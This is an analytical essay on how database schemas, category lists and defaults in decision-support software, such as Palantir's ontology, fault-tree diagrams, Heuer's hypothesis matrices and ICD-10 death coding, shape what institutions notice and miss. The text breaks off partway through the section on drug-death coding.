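# How the Data Schema of Decision-Support Software Shapes What Institutions Notice and Miss

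## What a data schema is and how it can shape judgment

A data schema is the design of a database. It sets which kinds of thing the database can hold, which facts it can record about each, and how users can link one to another. Police forces, hospitals, intelligence agencies and statistical offices keep much of what they know in databases, and their decision-makers often see an event only as a set of records on a screen. The records they see usually depend on decision-support software, which selects, arranges or scores information for the person making the decision.

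Someone designs a data schema before the events it will record happen. A detective opening a case file picks from a list of offence types that a committee or contractor settled years earlier, and rarely has a reason to think about the list. It is not obvious how far such design choices change what people notice, because when an institution misses something there is nearly always another possible cause, such as a rule, a careless entry, or a colleague who knew and told nobody.

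### A database with no place for witnesses

Suppose a small police force keeps its incidents in a database with two tables.

| Table | Facts about each entry | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | offence number, date, street, offence type, status, notes | to any number of suspects |
| Suspects | suspect number, name, date of birth, address | to any number of offences |

Each table stands for an entity type, a kind of thing the database can hold. Each fact goes in a field, which holds one piece of information. The offence number and the suspect number are identifiers, codes the software uses to link records about the same thing. If one clerk enters a man in January as Jon Hale, number 212, and another enters him in March as John Hale, number 340, the database lists him as two people. Deciding that both records describe the same man is called entity resolution, and until somebody does it, a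 search for repeat suspects won't find Hale.

The offence type field offers a list that runs from burglary to assault and ends in "other", a residual category for whatever does not fit the named ones. In *Residual Categories*, the sociologist Susan Leigh Star (2010) gives familiar examples from opinion surveys, such as "none of the above" and "not applicable". A new kind of doorstep fraud will go into "other" along with unrelated offences, and nobody will see a pattern until someone reads the notes one by one.

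When an officer starts the software, it shows open offences from the last 28 days, newest first. This is a default, meaning a value, view or action that the software supplies unless the user changes it. To record an incident, the officer goes through a fixed order of screens, called a workflow, with offence type first, then suspect, then notes. The suspect screen already has a "save" button, so busy officers will press it and never reach the notes.

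This database makes some questions easy to answer, such as which suspects are linked to more than one burglary on Mill Street since January. The software follows the links from the street's burglaries to the suspects and counts how many each suspect has. This takes a second, while a clerk with paper files would need a day.

Suppose the same neighbour, a Mrs Okafor at number 14, saw a white van before each of three burglaries on Mill Street, and a different officer attended each one. One typed "Mrs Okafor saw van" in the notes, another typed "neighbour at 14 saw van", and the third saved the record without mentioning her. The sergeant cannot use the database to find people who witnessed more than one offence, because witnesses have no entries of their own and so no identifiers for the software to count. A text search for "Okafor" finds only one of the three records, and only someone who already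 has the name would think to run it. An officer could enter her as a suspect and type "witness only" in the address field. That would make her repeated appearance easy to find, but it would also put her near the top of any list of people linked to several burglaries.

The design also determines which gaps in a record are visible. When an offence has no suspect, the record shows an empty box, and a sergeant may ask why it is empty. There is no box for witnesses, so the record doesn't show when one is missing.

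### Palantir's objects, properties, links and actions

Real systems are larger but have the same parts. Palantir Technologies is an American software company, founded in 2004, whose clients have included the CIA, JP Morgan and the police departments of New York and Los Angeles. It calls its schema an ontology, which its documentation page *Core concepts* defines as "a categorization of the world". An object type defines a real-world entity or event, a property defines a characteristic of it, and a link type defines a relationship between two object types. Palantir compares an object type to a dataset, an object to a row and a property to a column. In these terms, Suspect and Offence are object types, date of birth is a property, and there is no object type for Witness.

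Palantir has two features that the invented database lacks, action types and Object Views. An action type is a set of changes that a user can make at once to objects, properties and links, along with any side effects they trigger. An Object View is a page that gathers the key information about one object, its linked objects, and related metrics and dashboards, so whoever lays out the page for an offence decides what the sergeant sees first.

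Palantir's *The Ontology system* calls objects the "nouns" and actions the "verbs" of an organisation. In its examples, an airline might model flights, aircraft and crew manifests, and a hospital might model patients, nurse schedules, medical supplies and bed capacities. The hospital examples don't include relatives, such as a daughter who sits with a patient every afternoon and may be the first to see that he has become confused, though the hospital could add a type for them. Palantir describes the result as a "full-fidelity representation" of the operational world, shared by staff and AI agents. That is hard to reconcile with "a categorization of the world", because a categorization necessarily leaves things out, and software can at most be faithful to the categories somebody chose.

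A schema can also make people notice what they would otherwise have missed. Palantir's documentation page *Why create an Ontology?* describes how a fictional maker of medical equipment responds to the failure of a supplier. A manager starts from the missing raw material and follows the schema's links to the surgical masks whose production is at risk, then to every customer order that depends on them. If the warehouse, factory and sales office had separate systems, tracing the same chain would take several phone calls, any of which might fail. But the software in this example also limits what people can notice, because by default it hides financial figures from additional teams as they join the response.

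Microsoft, like Palantir, builds software of this kind. Its product, which is in preview according to Microsoft's *Ontology overview*, has entity types, properties and relationships.

### How traces become things to reason about

*Programming Insight* (Udekwu, 2017), a doctoral dissertation in rhetoric at Berkeley, gives the fullest account of how this design affects an investigation. Udekwu read Palantir's patents, blog posts and conference talks and went through its demonstration videos screen by screen, but did not watch analysts at work. The study is therefore good evidence about the design but much weaker evidence about what users notice.

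The raw data is mostly records that machines create when people use them, such as a login, a call record or the swipe of a door badge. A program called a parser splits the data into units (one line of a web server's log is one request for a page) and extracts the date, the address and whatever else the client wants. The software then turns these pieces into objects. Clients define their own object types, but each type descends from one of three that Palantir built in: entity, event and document. A screen from one of the patents shows sample types for intelligence work, including "terrorist organization", "mosque", "suicide bomber" and "business". Whoever chose these types had to guess in advance that they would be useful, and that mosques belonged in the same set as suicide bombers.

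In Gotham, Palantir's product for investigations, analysts arrange the objects on a graph. Links such as kinship, party membership, phone calls and bank transfers all appear as lines on a blank white background. Udekwu argues that this flattening hides most of the social and historical depth of a relationship. The concern seems reasonable, since a line for a brother may look much like a line for a misdialled number.

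One demonstration, a hunt for a mole in an embassy, shows the whole sequence. An import tool turns network logs, badge records and staff records into objects. The analyst looks for badge events missing an entry or exit time, which suggests that someone followed a colleague through a door. Employee 30 does this in a weekly pattern. The analyst then checks who shares an office with employee 30 and notices that the officemate's computer has sent data to an address outside the embassy. A search around that address returns twelve embassy computers and eighteen transmissions. Comparing the timing of those transmissions with the badge records points back to employee 30.

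This chain of reasoning is impressive, and each step depends on the schema. The analyst could find the missing exit times only because a badge event has a field for an exit time. But the company that made the software also wrote the puzzle, and the culprit left traces in the logs that the tool imported. A mole who carried papers out in a coat would have left no transmission to find. Such demonstrations show that the design can help people see a connection, but not how often it leads them to miss one.

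According to Udekwu, the ontology passes on "preferred modes of comprehension" to analysts across an organisation. This can lead to what the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith called the inscription error, in which a person builds assumptions into a computer system and later reads them back off it as if they were a discovery. A police chief who concluded from the two-table database that a handful of repeat suspects account for the burglaries on Mill Street might be making this error, since suspects are the only people the database can record.

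Udekwu also reports facts that count against a strong version of the claim. The software keeps the source data in its original form and indexes it, so an analyst can go back to the log or e-mail behind an object. Each property carries a record of where it came from. An administrator can also add or change object types in an editor without rebuilding the underlying data store, which is why Palantir calls the ontology "dynamic". In such a system, the missing witness type would be easy to add once somebody noticed that it was missing.

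### The company's case

Palantir says its software strengthens human judgment and leaves it in charge. The company traces this approach to PayPal, where its founders' circle had fought payment fraud. It says competitors tried to automate fraud detection, while PayPal survived by making its human investigators more effective. In *The relationship of man and machine*, co-founder Stephen Cohen (2013) described the platform's aim as enabling people to do the analytical reasoning that machines cannot seem to replicate.

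Paula Kift, a privacy engineer at Palantir, made the argument at more length in 2019, in reply to about:intel's *Discussion Prompt* on information overload in intelligence agencies. Kift wrote that computers execute commands, whereas people assign meaning and understand causes. Software should therefore turn documents, reports and tables into persons, objects and events, map the relationships between them, and leave the analyst to ask the right questions. Kift's best point is that an automated model fails when a variable turns up that nobody built into it, because it cannot detect that such a variable might exist, while a human analyst can feel that something is not quite right. Kift concedes that analysts still misread data and that designers have biases too.

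But an analyst needs some contact with the unexpected variable to feel uneasy about it. A sergeant who walks down Mill Street or reads the officers' notes has that contact. A sergeant who sees only the objects on the graph will lack it for roughly the things the model leaves out. The company's argument therefore holds to the extent that people open the source documents, talk to colleagues and know the field, and neither Kift nor Udekwu measured whether they do. Palantir's emphasis has also shifted since then, and its current documentation describes a "journey from augmentation to automation".

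### Why categories are hard to see

The idea that a filing system carries a point of view is older than Palantir. Its best-known statement is *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), which studies the international classification of diseases, a catalogue of nursing tasks and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. The book describes a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to get some kind of work done. Ideally, the boxes follow one consistent principle, never overlap and cover everything. No working system that Bowker and Star examined met these conditions, and they doubted that any could.

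Bowker and Star also argue that people stop noticing categories as they use them. People complain about a new form, learn it, and eventually stop seeing it, so the better a system works, the harder it is to notice. In their example, one clerk regards abortion as a crime and leaves it out of a medical database, while another regards it as a routine procedure and enters it. A third person later compiles statistics from that database for a court case. The figures would not be comparable, and someone reading them might not be able to tell.

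The most quoted sentence in *Sorting Things Out* says that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". The book immediately adds that this is inescapable and not inherently bad, but that it is an ethical choice and therefore dangerous. Readers sometimes take the quoted sentence as an accusation.

Their nursing case shows why leaving information out of a record can have advantages. Hospital records had so little space for nursing that one nurse complained "we were just thrown in with the cost of the room". Researchers in Iowa then drew up a list of 336 nursing interventions so that the work would appear in the record. But the nurses who built the list knew that once managers could see the work, they could also time it, cost it and hand it to cheaper staff. A police force might similarly choose to leave witnesses out of a widely shared database, because a leaked list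 of people who talk to the police could put them in danger.

The argument is a limited guide to particular cases, though. The work that presents it acknowledges that the make-up of a classification does not simply predict how people will use it. Every schema necessarily leaves something out, but whether an omission changed a decision has to be investigated in each case.

### How a schema could cause a miss

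The sergeant could miss Mrs Okafor through several failures, which are worth distinguishing because fixing one would not fix another.

Perhaps the fact was never recorded or linked. One officer wrote no notes, and no identifier links the notes of the other two. The unlinked records for Jon and John Hale are the same kind of failure. Skill with the software will not help much with this. The force has to change the form or the tables, or get better at entity resolution.

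The force may also have recorded the fact, but the software did not show it when the sergeant made the decision. Suppose the force has since added a witness table and filled it in properly, but the opening screen still lists only the last 28 days. The burglaries happened six weeks apart. The sergeant has ten minutes before a briefing and doesn't see the information needed, although it is all in the database, one click away. Showing a longer period by default would fix this.

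A sergeant who knows that the software has nowhere to record witnesses will call the officers who attended, but a newcomer may assume the page is complete and conclude that nobody saw anything. Designers can make this mistake more or less likely. In Palantir's access controls, as Udekwu describes them, a user with "no access" to a fact gets no sign that it exists, so the page looks just as it would if there were no such fact. A user with "discovery access" learns that something is there and how to ask for it, but not what it is.

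People can fail to allow for a gap only where one exists, so this kind of miss always accompanies one of the others. But databases often lack facts without causing harm, because the people who use them know roughly what is missing. An audit of a schema, however thorough, therefore cannot show by itself that anyone was misled.

### Two rival explanations

Policy or poor data could instead have caused the miss. The force may have a rule against taking witnesses' names for minor burglaries, so a witness table would stay empty. Or the table may exist, but officers fill it in badly. Bowker and Star cite evidence that doctors who complete death certificates have favourite categories, a habit that redesigning the list would not fix alone.

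The other rival explanation is that staff work around the software. They keep notebooks, telephone each other, and put what they need in the notes field. Such habits often make sense, and Bowker and Star describe them with a phrase borrowed from earlier sociologists, "good organizational reasons for bad organizational records". If these habits are common, the database is a poor guide to what the institution knows, and an outsider who studies only the schema will find blind spots that the staff don't have. Workarounds can also cause harm, as when Mrs Okafor becomes a suspect.

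These explanations lead to different expectations about what would happen if the force added a witness table, and about where the misses fall.

| Explanation | After the force adds a witness table | Where the misses fall |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Officers fill it in, and repeat witnesses come to light | On whatever lacks a slot, whoever made the entry |
| Policy | It stays empty until the rule changes | In paper files too, and in any other software under the same rule |
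| Poor data | It fills up patchily | Unevenly, by officer or station, and also in fields that always existed |
| Workarounds | Decisions hardly change, since staff already knew | In the database, much less in the decisions |

The cleanest evidence comes from an experiment that randomly assigns people to see the same facts in one of two arrangements and compares what they notice. The next best comes from a working institution that changed a form or default while its rules and staff stayed the same, preferably with a second site that did not change. Where neither exists, researchers can at least ask exactly what was on the screen and whether the missing fact was available elsewhere in the institution at the time, in a paper file or a staff member's memory.

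The effects of policy and schema are often hard to distinguish because the managers who wrote the rule also ordered the software, but timing can help. Systems of categories are slow and expensive to change, as Bowker and Star point out, so they tend to outlast the decisions behind them. If the force drops its rule about witnesses in January, but witnesses are still missing from its picture of Mill Street until a contractor rebuilds the form in September, the form is the more likely cause during those eight months.

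Official inquiries supply some of the most detailed evidence, but they have their own bias because they start from a known disaster and work back to the record that somebody should have seen. They leave out the many mornings when the 28-day list contained everything the sergeant needed.

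## Experiments on incomplete lists: fault trees and hypothesis matrices

Experiments avoid the bias of official inquiries. The best-known experiment on incomplete lists, published in 1978 by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, is about cars that won't start. It used a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways a system can fail. Engineers draw fault trees for systems such as nuclear reactors, which have had too few accidents to rely on statistics. People who read the diagram see only the branches that someone chose to draw.

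### A car that won't start

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports an experiment in which college students looked at a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, delaying its driver by at least a minute. The students estimated how many of every 100 such delays came from each cause. The full diagram had six named causes, with smaller ones under each (such as lights left on and cold weather under the battery), and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Two more groups saw diagrams with three of the six causes missing.

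The instructions warned everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", which was why the tree had an "all other problems" branch, a residual category like the one in the Mill Street database. A student who allowed for the missing causes would have counted them under that branch. The bottom row of the table estimates what the answer would then have been, based on the responses of the students or mechanics who saw the full list.

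| Estimated delays per 100 | Students, full list (93 people) | Students, short list A (29) | Students, short list B (26) | Mechanics, full list (13) | Mechanics, short list A (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | not shown | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | not shown | 35.7 | 10.8 | not shown |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | not shown | 9.6 | about 23 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | not shown | 34.3 | 24.8 | not shown |
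| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | not shown | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Mischief | 5.1 | not shown | 7.3 | 2.5 | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| "All other", with full allowance for the missing causes | | 46.8 | 61.1 | | 44.1 |

On the full list, students blamed the starting system, the ignition and mischief for 39 delays in every 100. Short list A left out these three causes, so the students who saw it should have added all 39 to "all other problems". They added about 6, and most of the rest went to the battery and the fuel system. They answered almost as if the missing causes did not exist. Deleting those causes from the full list and scaling the remainder up to 100 gives battery 43, fuel 32, other engine problems 12 and everything else 13, which is very close to the students' answers. The group with short list B did a little better, perhaps because a flat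 battery is an easy cause to remember.

A second study replicated the result and also found that people who saw a shortened diagram thought failures to start were less common overall. This finding may matter more to an institution, because it means an incomplete list can make the whole problem look smaller as well as distort each cause's apparent share of it. Removing large parts of the diagram barely changed how complete people judged it to be.

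The bottom row of the table may not be correct, because it comes from other people's estimates, which nobody compared with the records of a breakdown service. The experiment shows that two groups who should have agreed did not, and that the diagram caused the difference.

The psychologists repeated the task with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues call them "almost as insensitive" as lay people. Heuer (1999) gives a milder account in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles first written for CIA analysts. He writes that the mechanics raised the "other" category only half as much as they should have, and that non-mechanics did much worse.

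The figures are closer to Heuer's reading. The mechanics with short list A put 21.5 delays under "all other problems", about half of the 44.1 that full allowance required. Starting from their colleagues' figure of 6.0, they covered about 41% of the distance to full allowance, while students with the same list covered 16%. Experience seems to have reduced the error considerably, but more than half of it remained. The two groups had only 29 mechanics in total, so a few unusual answers could have moved these averages.

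### Why people don't allow for what is missing

Slovic and colleagues write that "what was out of sight was effectively out of mind", and the explanation they favour is availability, the habit of judging something likely when examples come easily to mind. A diagram that shows the battery reminds people of it, but if the diagram omits the ignition, they have to remember the ignition unaided.

There are at least two other possible explanations. The categories may be ambiguous. Someone whose diagram has no branch for the starting system might count a dead starter as a battery problem, in which case they have remembered the cause but put it under the nearest heading. People may also trust the diagram, assuming that whoever drew it knew about cars and was unlikely to leave out anything important. It would then be reasonable for them to give a small number for "all other problems", even though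 the diagram is misleading.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability, ambiguity and credibility against each other as explanations. They varied how believable the diagram's cover story was and, to isolate the role of availability, separately observed how people generated causes of a fault. The design is sensible because all three explanations predict the same low number in the original experiment.

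Which explanation is right matters to software designers because each suggests a different repair. If the problem is availability, the form could ask users to name further causes. If it is ambiguity, the categories need clearer definitions. If people trust the list too much, telling them who wrote it and what the writers left out may be enough. I expect trust to be stronger in a police station than in a psychology laboratory, where students have some reason to suspect a trick.

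Some direct evidence supports the first of these repairs. In a test on managers that Dubé-Rioux and Russo published in 1988, generating further causes reduced the error. Ofir's findings in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* fit the mechanics' results. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but even they did not adjust completely for the missing branches.

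Ofir's title distinguishes the causes a person recalls from how easily they come to mind. Someone who struggles to think of a fifth cause may take the difficulty as a sign that few are left. A form that demands ten more causes could therefore do less good than one that asks for two.

### The pull towards equal shares

A list can also affect judgment when it leaves nothing out. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) studied partition dependence, in which probability judgments shift with how the possibilities are divided into categories. They argue that availability, ambiguity and people's guesses about what the experimenter wants cannot fully explain it. They suggest that people typically start by giving every listed event the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know.

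A related paper, *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, turns this idea into a model that adds two terms, one for how well the person's knowledge supports the event and one for an equal share. If the weights on the two terms add up to one, the model is:

P = (1 − w) × s + w × (1/n)

Here P is the probability the person states, s is the support for the event on a scale from 0 to 1, n is the number of categories on the list, and w is the weight the person gives to equal shares. A person with w = 0 ignores the layout of the list, while one with w = 1 knows nothing and divides 100% evenly among the categories.

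Suppose an inspector has to estimate the chance that the next report from Mill Street will be a burglary. In this invented example, the inspector's knowledge supports a figure of 20%, so s = 0.20, and w = 0.4. If the form offers burglary, violence and "other", the equal share is one third, and the inspector's estimate is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 1/3, or about 25%. If a new form splits violence into assault and robbery, and "other" into fraud, vandalism and a smaller "other", burglary becomes one of six categories. The equal share is then one sixth, and the estimate falls to 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 1/6, or about 19%, even though nothing has changed on Mill Street.

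Splitting burglary itself has the opposite effect. If the three-category form lists daytime and night-time burglary separately, it has four categories, and an equal split would give each kind of burglary a quarter, or half in total. The inspector's combined estimate for burglary rises from about 25% to 32%. A department that wants its problem to look large could therefore ask for more categories, though there may also be good reasons to add them.

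The wording of a question can be enough to suggest how to divide up the possibilities. In experiments, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked about the same event in two ways. In one version, they asked how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the coming week, which suggests two possibilities. In the other, they asked how likely it was that the week's hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Answers leaned towards one half in the first version and one seventh in the second.

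This finding has held up fairly well. Peer Community In, a service that organises reviews of research, describes a replication by Ding and Feldman (2025) with 603 American participants. The replication supported partition dependence in most of the scenarios, but with weaker effects than in the original. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as "mixed", while Ding and Feldman call it mostly successful, but this is largely a difference in labels. The effect seems real, though the 2003 figures probably overstate its size.

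*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. Their answers still depended on how the possibilities were divided into categories, even though a range would have let them admit that they did not know.

Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, also found the effect in choices, when people divided money among beneficiaries, spread experiences over future periods and chose from a menu. It was weaker among people with more experience of telling the options apart and among those with stronger preferences. Such people have a lower w in the formula.

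Partition dependence cannot explain all of the car experiment's result, however. If people give equal shares a weight of w, every category on the full list of seven receives at least w/7. The students attributed only 5.1 delays in 100 to mischief, so their w was at most about 0.36. On short list A, "all other problems" replaces four categories from the full list, so it loses four shares of w/7 and gains one of w/4. With w at its maximum, the expected answer would fall from 46.8 to about 35. The students said 14.0. This calculation assumes that w is the same for a list of four as for a list of seven, which may be wrong, but the remaining gap is large. Most of it seems to come from causes that the students did not think of, or did not count as "other".

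### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence analysts face a similar problem when they have to explain what a foreign government is doing. The usual approach, according to Heuer, is to pick the answer that seems most likely and look for evidence that supports it. The trouble is that the same evidence often supports other answers as well. Heuer's alternative is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a procedure built around a table, or matrix, of hypotheses against evidence. It has eight steps:

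1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of analysts who see things differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments for and against each one, including assumptions and things that are absent.
3. Put the hypotheses across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Refine the matrix. Reword, add or combine hypotheses, and remove evidence that does not help to distinguish between them.
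5. Judge how likely each hypothesis is, mainly by trying to disprove it.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items of evidence that might be wrong.
7. Report the likelihood of all the hypotheses, including the less likely ones.
8. Say what future events would show that the conclusion needs to change.

The third step depends on what Heuer calls diagnosticity, or how well evidence distinguishes between hypotheses. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. In Heuer's invented example, analysts ask whether Iraq will retaliate for the American bombing of its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein doesn't help them, because he might say that Iraq will or won't retaliate regardless of what he plans. An increase in radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents is more useful, because it is more likely if Iraq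 is going to retaliate.

Heuer counts the minuses, which mark evidence inconsistent with a hypothesis, and pays much less attention to the pluses, because an analyst can find a long list of facts consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. The hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely, although some minuses matter more than others. Heuer also insists that the matrix is only an aid to the analyst, who makes the decision.

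A matrix for the Mill Street burglaries shows where the procedure is weak. Suppose the sergeant lists John Hale, some local teenagers and a resident of the street as suspects. The last column is for suspects the sergeant leaves out, the crew of the white van that Mrs Okafor saw.

| Evidence | Hale | Teenagers | A resident | Van crew (never listed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three burglaries happened on weekday mornings | − (at work) | − (at school) | + | + |
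| The burglars took washing machines | − (no vehicle) | − (no vehicle) | − (hard to hide nearby) | + |
| The doors were undamaged | + | − | + | + |
| Minuses | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The sergeant will conclude that a resident probably did it. Every mark in the first three columns may be right, but scoring them carefully will not add the missing fourth column.

Heuer also allows a numerical version, in which each cell holds the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the evidence as a whole has a 4% chance of appearing if a resident is guilty, 1% if Hale is, and 1% if the teenagers are, and that the sergeant starts by treating the three hypotheses as equally likely. The resident's probability is then 67% (4 divided by the total of 6). If the van crew had been on the list with the same starting chance, and the evidence had a 40% chance under that hypothesis, the total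 would be 46, giving the resident about 9% and the van crew 87%. The resident is four times as likely as Hale in both calculations. Scoring can therefore compare the listed hypotheses correctly while giving each of them a probability that is far too high.

Heuer acknowledges that step one is a weak point, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities and an analyst who never thinks of the right hypothesis will not get the right answer. Step four gives the analyst a second chance to add a hypothesis. The sergeant might add a suspect at this step if the matrix has strong minuses in every column, since a fact that fits nobody on the list suggests that somebody is missing.

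But the evidence in the matrix depends partly on the hypotheses. Heuer tells analysts to ask what they should expect to see if each hypothesis were true, and points out that each leads to different questions. A sergeant who never considers a van crew has no reason to ask the neighbours about vans. If the database also has no place for witnesses, the matrix will lack both the column for the van crew and the most useful row of evidence, but it may still look complete.

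Heuer supports the method with the example of India's 1998 nuclear test. American intelligence agencies had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. Heuer argues that if analysts had used the method, one hypothesis "would certainly have been" that India was planning a test and hiding the preparations. They would then have asked whether they could expect to see evidence of a concealed test, and would have taken the danger more seriously.

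In the last part of this argument, Heuer is right to distinguish an unproved hypothesis from a disproved one, because a lack of evidence counts for little when someone is hiding it. The word "certainly" is harder to accept. The right hypothesis is easy to list after the test, and the procedure's only help with listing hypotheses is to have people with different backgrounds brainstorm together. Heuer calls the method "proven", but also says that it cannot guarantee a correct answer. It would take controlled trials, rather than one past failure, to show whether the method makes analysts more accurate overall.

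Partition dependence is also a problem for hypothesis matrices. If analysts lean towards giving each hypothesis an equal probability, the probabilities they report in step seven will depend partly on how many columns the matrix has. Heuer's advice to group hypotheses when there are more than about seven, and to merge or divide them in step four, is a reasonable way to keep a matrix manageable, but it changes the number of columns. Two teams with the same evidence could disagree because one listed "a minor attack" and "a major attack" as separate hypotheses and the other combined them.

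Heuer is more hopeful about lists in his chapter on structuring problems. He says that writing one down gets the obvious answers out of the way, and that people are a little compulsive, so they want to keep adding to it. This is compatible with the car experiment, because the students and mechanics received a finished diagram from someone else, whereas Heuer has in mind a list that the analyst is still writing. The sergeant might do better to write down possible culprits before opening the software. Heuer also recommends identifying which facts are missing, considering what each might turn out to be, and lowering one's confidence accordingly.

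### Minutes on paper, months with a database

The car experiment rules out both rival explanations. No policy stopped the students from putting 47 delays under "all other problems", no clerk had entered bad data, and they had no colleagues to telephone. The shortened list alone changed their answers. Because these workplace conditions were absent, the experiment cannot show how much of the error would survive in a workplace, where a mechanic can open the bonnet and find a faulty ignition whether or not it appears on a diagram.

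The task also differs from using a database because students had to guess how many cases belonged under "all other problems", whereas a database counts them. If clerks put 47 of every 100 incidents under "other", a manager who looks at the totals can see that something is wrong with the list. This check works only if clerks use the category as intended, which is uncertain in official statistics such as causes of death. If they choose the nearest named category instead, as the ambiguity explanation suggests they might, the totals will look normal.

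In some ways the experiment was easier than ordinary work, because participants were told that the list was probably incomplete and the page had a box for missing items. The opening screen of a police database may give neither hint, and an automated aid that fails to flag a problem gives no sign that anything is missing. Heuer similarly argues that in intelligence work, missing information is normal and harder to recognise than a missing part of a car.

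Having more than a few minutes does not necessarily solve the problem. Slovic and colleagues list failures that engineers overlooked despite having far longer. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables were too close together. These cases are reason to doubt that complete lists are common, but they concern the experts who drew up the lists, so they aren't evidence of how well other experts would have corrected for the gaps when reading them.

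Experience should help when it exposes people to things outside the list. The mechanics had spent years working on cars with failed ignitions, and they could draw on that when the diagram omitted the ignition. Reading records from the two-table database for ten years would not help an analyst with witnesses in this way, though it might make them more confident than a newcomer.

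## Death certificates: counting drug deaths by type of drug

A statistics office can count its "other" cases, which the students in the car experiment could not do, but the count depends on the category someone chose for each record. Drug deaths in the United States are a useful case because the government keeps both the codes and the words that doctors and coroners wrote, so researchers can check how much detail was lost in coding.

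### From a death to a code

A medical examiner or coroner usually certifies the cause of an overdose death. The certifier can draw on an autopsy, the death scene, toxicology tests and the person's medical history (Anderson 2023, *Implementation of ICD 11 for Mortality Reporting in the US*). The certificate then goes through the state registrar to the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

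The certifier fills out the death certificate in ordinary words. Part I has a few lines for the chain of events that led to the death, with the immediate cause at the top and the underlying cause at the bottom. Part II lists other conditions that contributed, and a separate box describes how the injury happened.

Coders and software then turn the words into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes. Under CDC's *Instructions for Classifying the Multiple Causes of Death, ICD-10, 2025* (2025), an overdose gets codes for the external cause, such as X42 or X44 for accidental poisoning, and codes beginning with T for the type of drug. A program selects one underlying cause for each death, and analysts query the codes to produce their tables.

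The external cause code gives little detail about drugs. If a certifier names morphine and the antidepressant venlafaxine, the coder uses X44, accidental poisoning by "other and unspecified drugs", because the two drugs would get different codes if each were listed alone. The certifier specified both drugs, but anyone who wants to know what they were has to look at the T codes.

### Why the ICD has the categories it has

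Practical limits have shaped the ICD from the beginning. Bowker and Star report that the first edition had about 200 diseases because no more would fit on the large census sheets then in use. The ICD is also a statistical classification, so it includes only diseases common enough to matter statistically. For deaths caused by animals, the 1948 edition had separate categories only for dogs and rats.

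Recording everything on a death certificate was never realistic. A 1927 manual on deaths with several causes listed some 8,300 terms, which could combine in 34 million ways. According to Bowker and Star, a complete guide to filling in the certificate would have taken 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each, and most doctors find filling it in boring.

Some deaths will not fit any list of manageable length, so the ICD needs residual categories. Its designers put "not elsewhere classified" in many places and never made it a top-level category. Bowker and Star explain that this keeps the effects of uncertainty local, because doubtful cases are not all assigned to one disease. This arrangement helps people who use the statistics, since a death under "other synthetic narcotics" is still recognisably an opioid death. But without a single large "other" total to watch, they have to notice growth in the right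 small category to see that the list is out of date.

### Fentanyl under ICD-10

The United States has coded deaths using the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10) since 1999. ICD-10 has separate codes for heroin (T40.1), methadone (T40.3) and cocaine (T40.5), but not for fentanyl, the drug now named most often on death certificates for overdoses. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, is coded as T40.4, "other synthetic narcotics". In *Drugs Most Frequently Involved in Drug Overdose Deaths*, Garnett, Cisewski and Ahmad (2026) point out that Demerol, tramadol, nitazenes and Suboxone have the same code. Tramadol is a prescription painkiller, Suboxone is a treatment for opioid addiction, and nitazenes are illicit opioids that can be stronger than fentanyl, so a health department would want to respond differently to a rise in each.

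The examples in CDC's coding manual show how much depends on the certifier's wording.

| Words on the certificate | Drug poisoning codes |
|---|---|
| "Adverse reaction to fentanyl" | T40.4 |
| "Toxicity - multiple drugs including cocaine, fentanyl, heroin and hydrocodone" | T50.9 (unspecified drug), T40.5, T40.4, T40.1, T40.2 |
| "Drug intoxication", with no drug named | T50.9 |
| "Multidrug toxicity", with "Used fentanyl and cocaine" in the box for how the injury happened | T50.9 |

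When a certifier writes only "drug intoxication", the most precise code the coder can enter is T50.9. A certifier who writes "Used fentanyl and cocaine" has named the drugs, but CDC tells coders to treat that phrase as a description of drug use, so they enter codes for opioid use and cocaine use (F11.9 and F14.9) instead of the poisoning codes. An analyst who counts opioid deaths by their T40 codes will miss such a death.

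Other coding rules can remove detail. Coders enter the same code only once per line, so fentanyl and tramadol on one line produce a single T40.4. They keep no more than eight codes per line and 14 per certificate, and drug codes are among the first they delete. Probably few certificates reach these limits, since deaths overall average three causes each.

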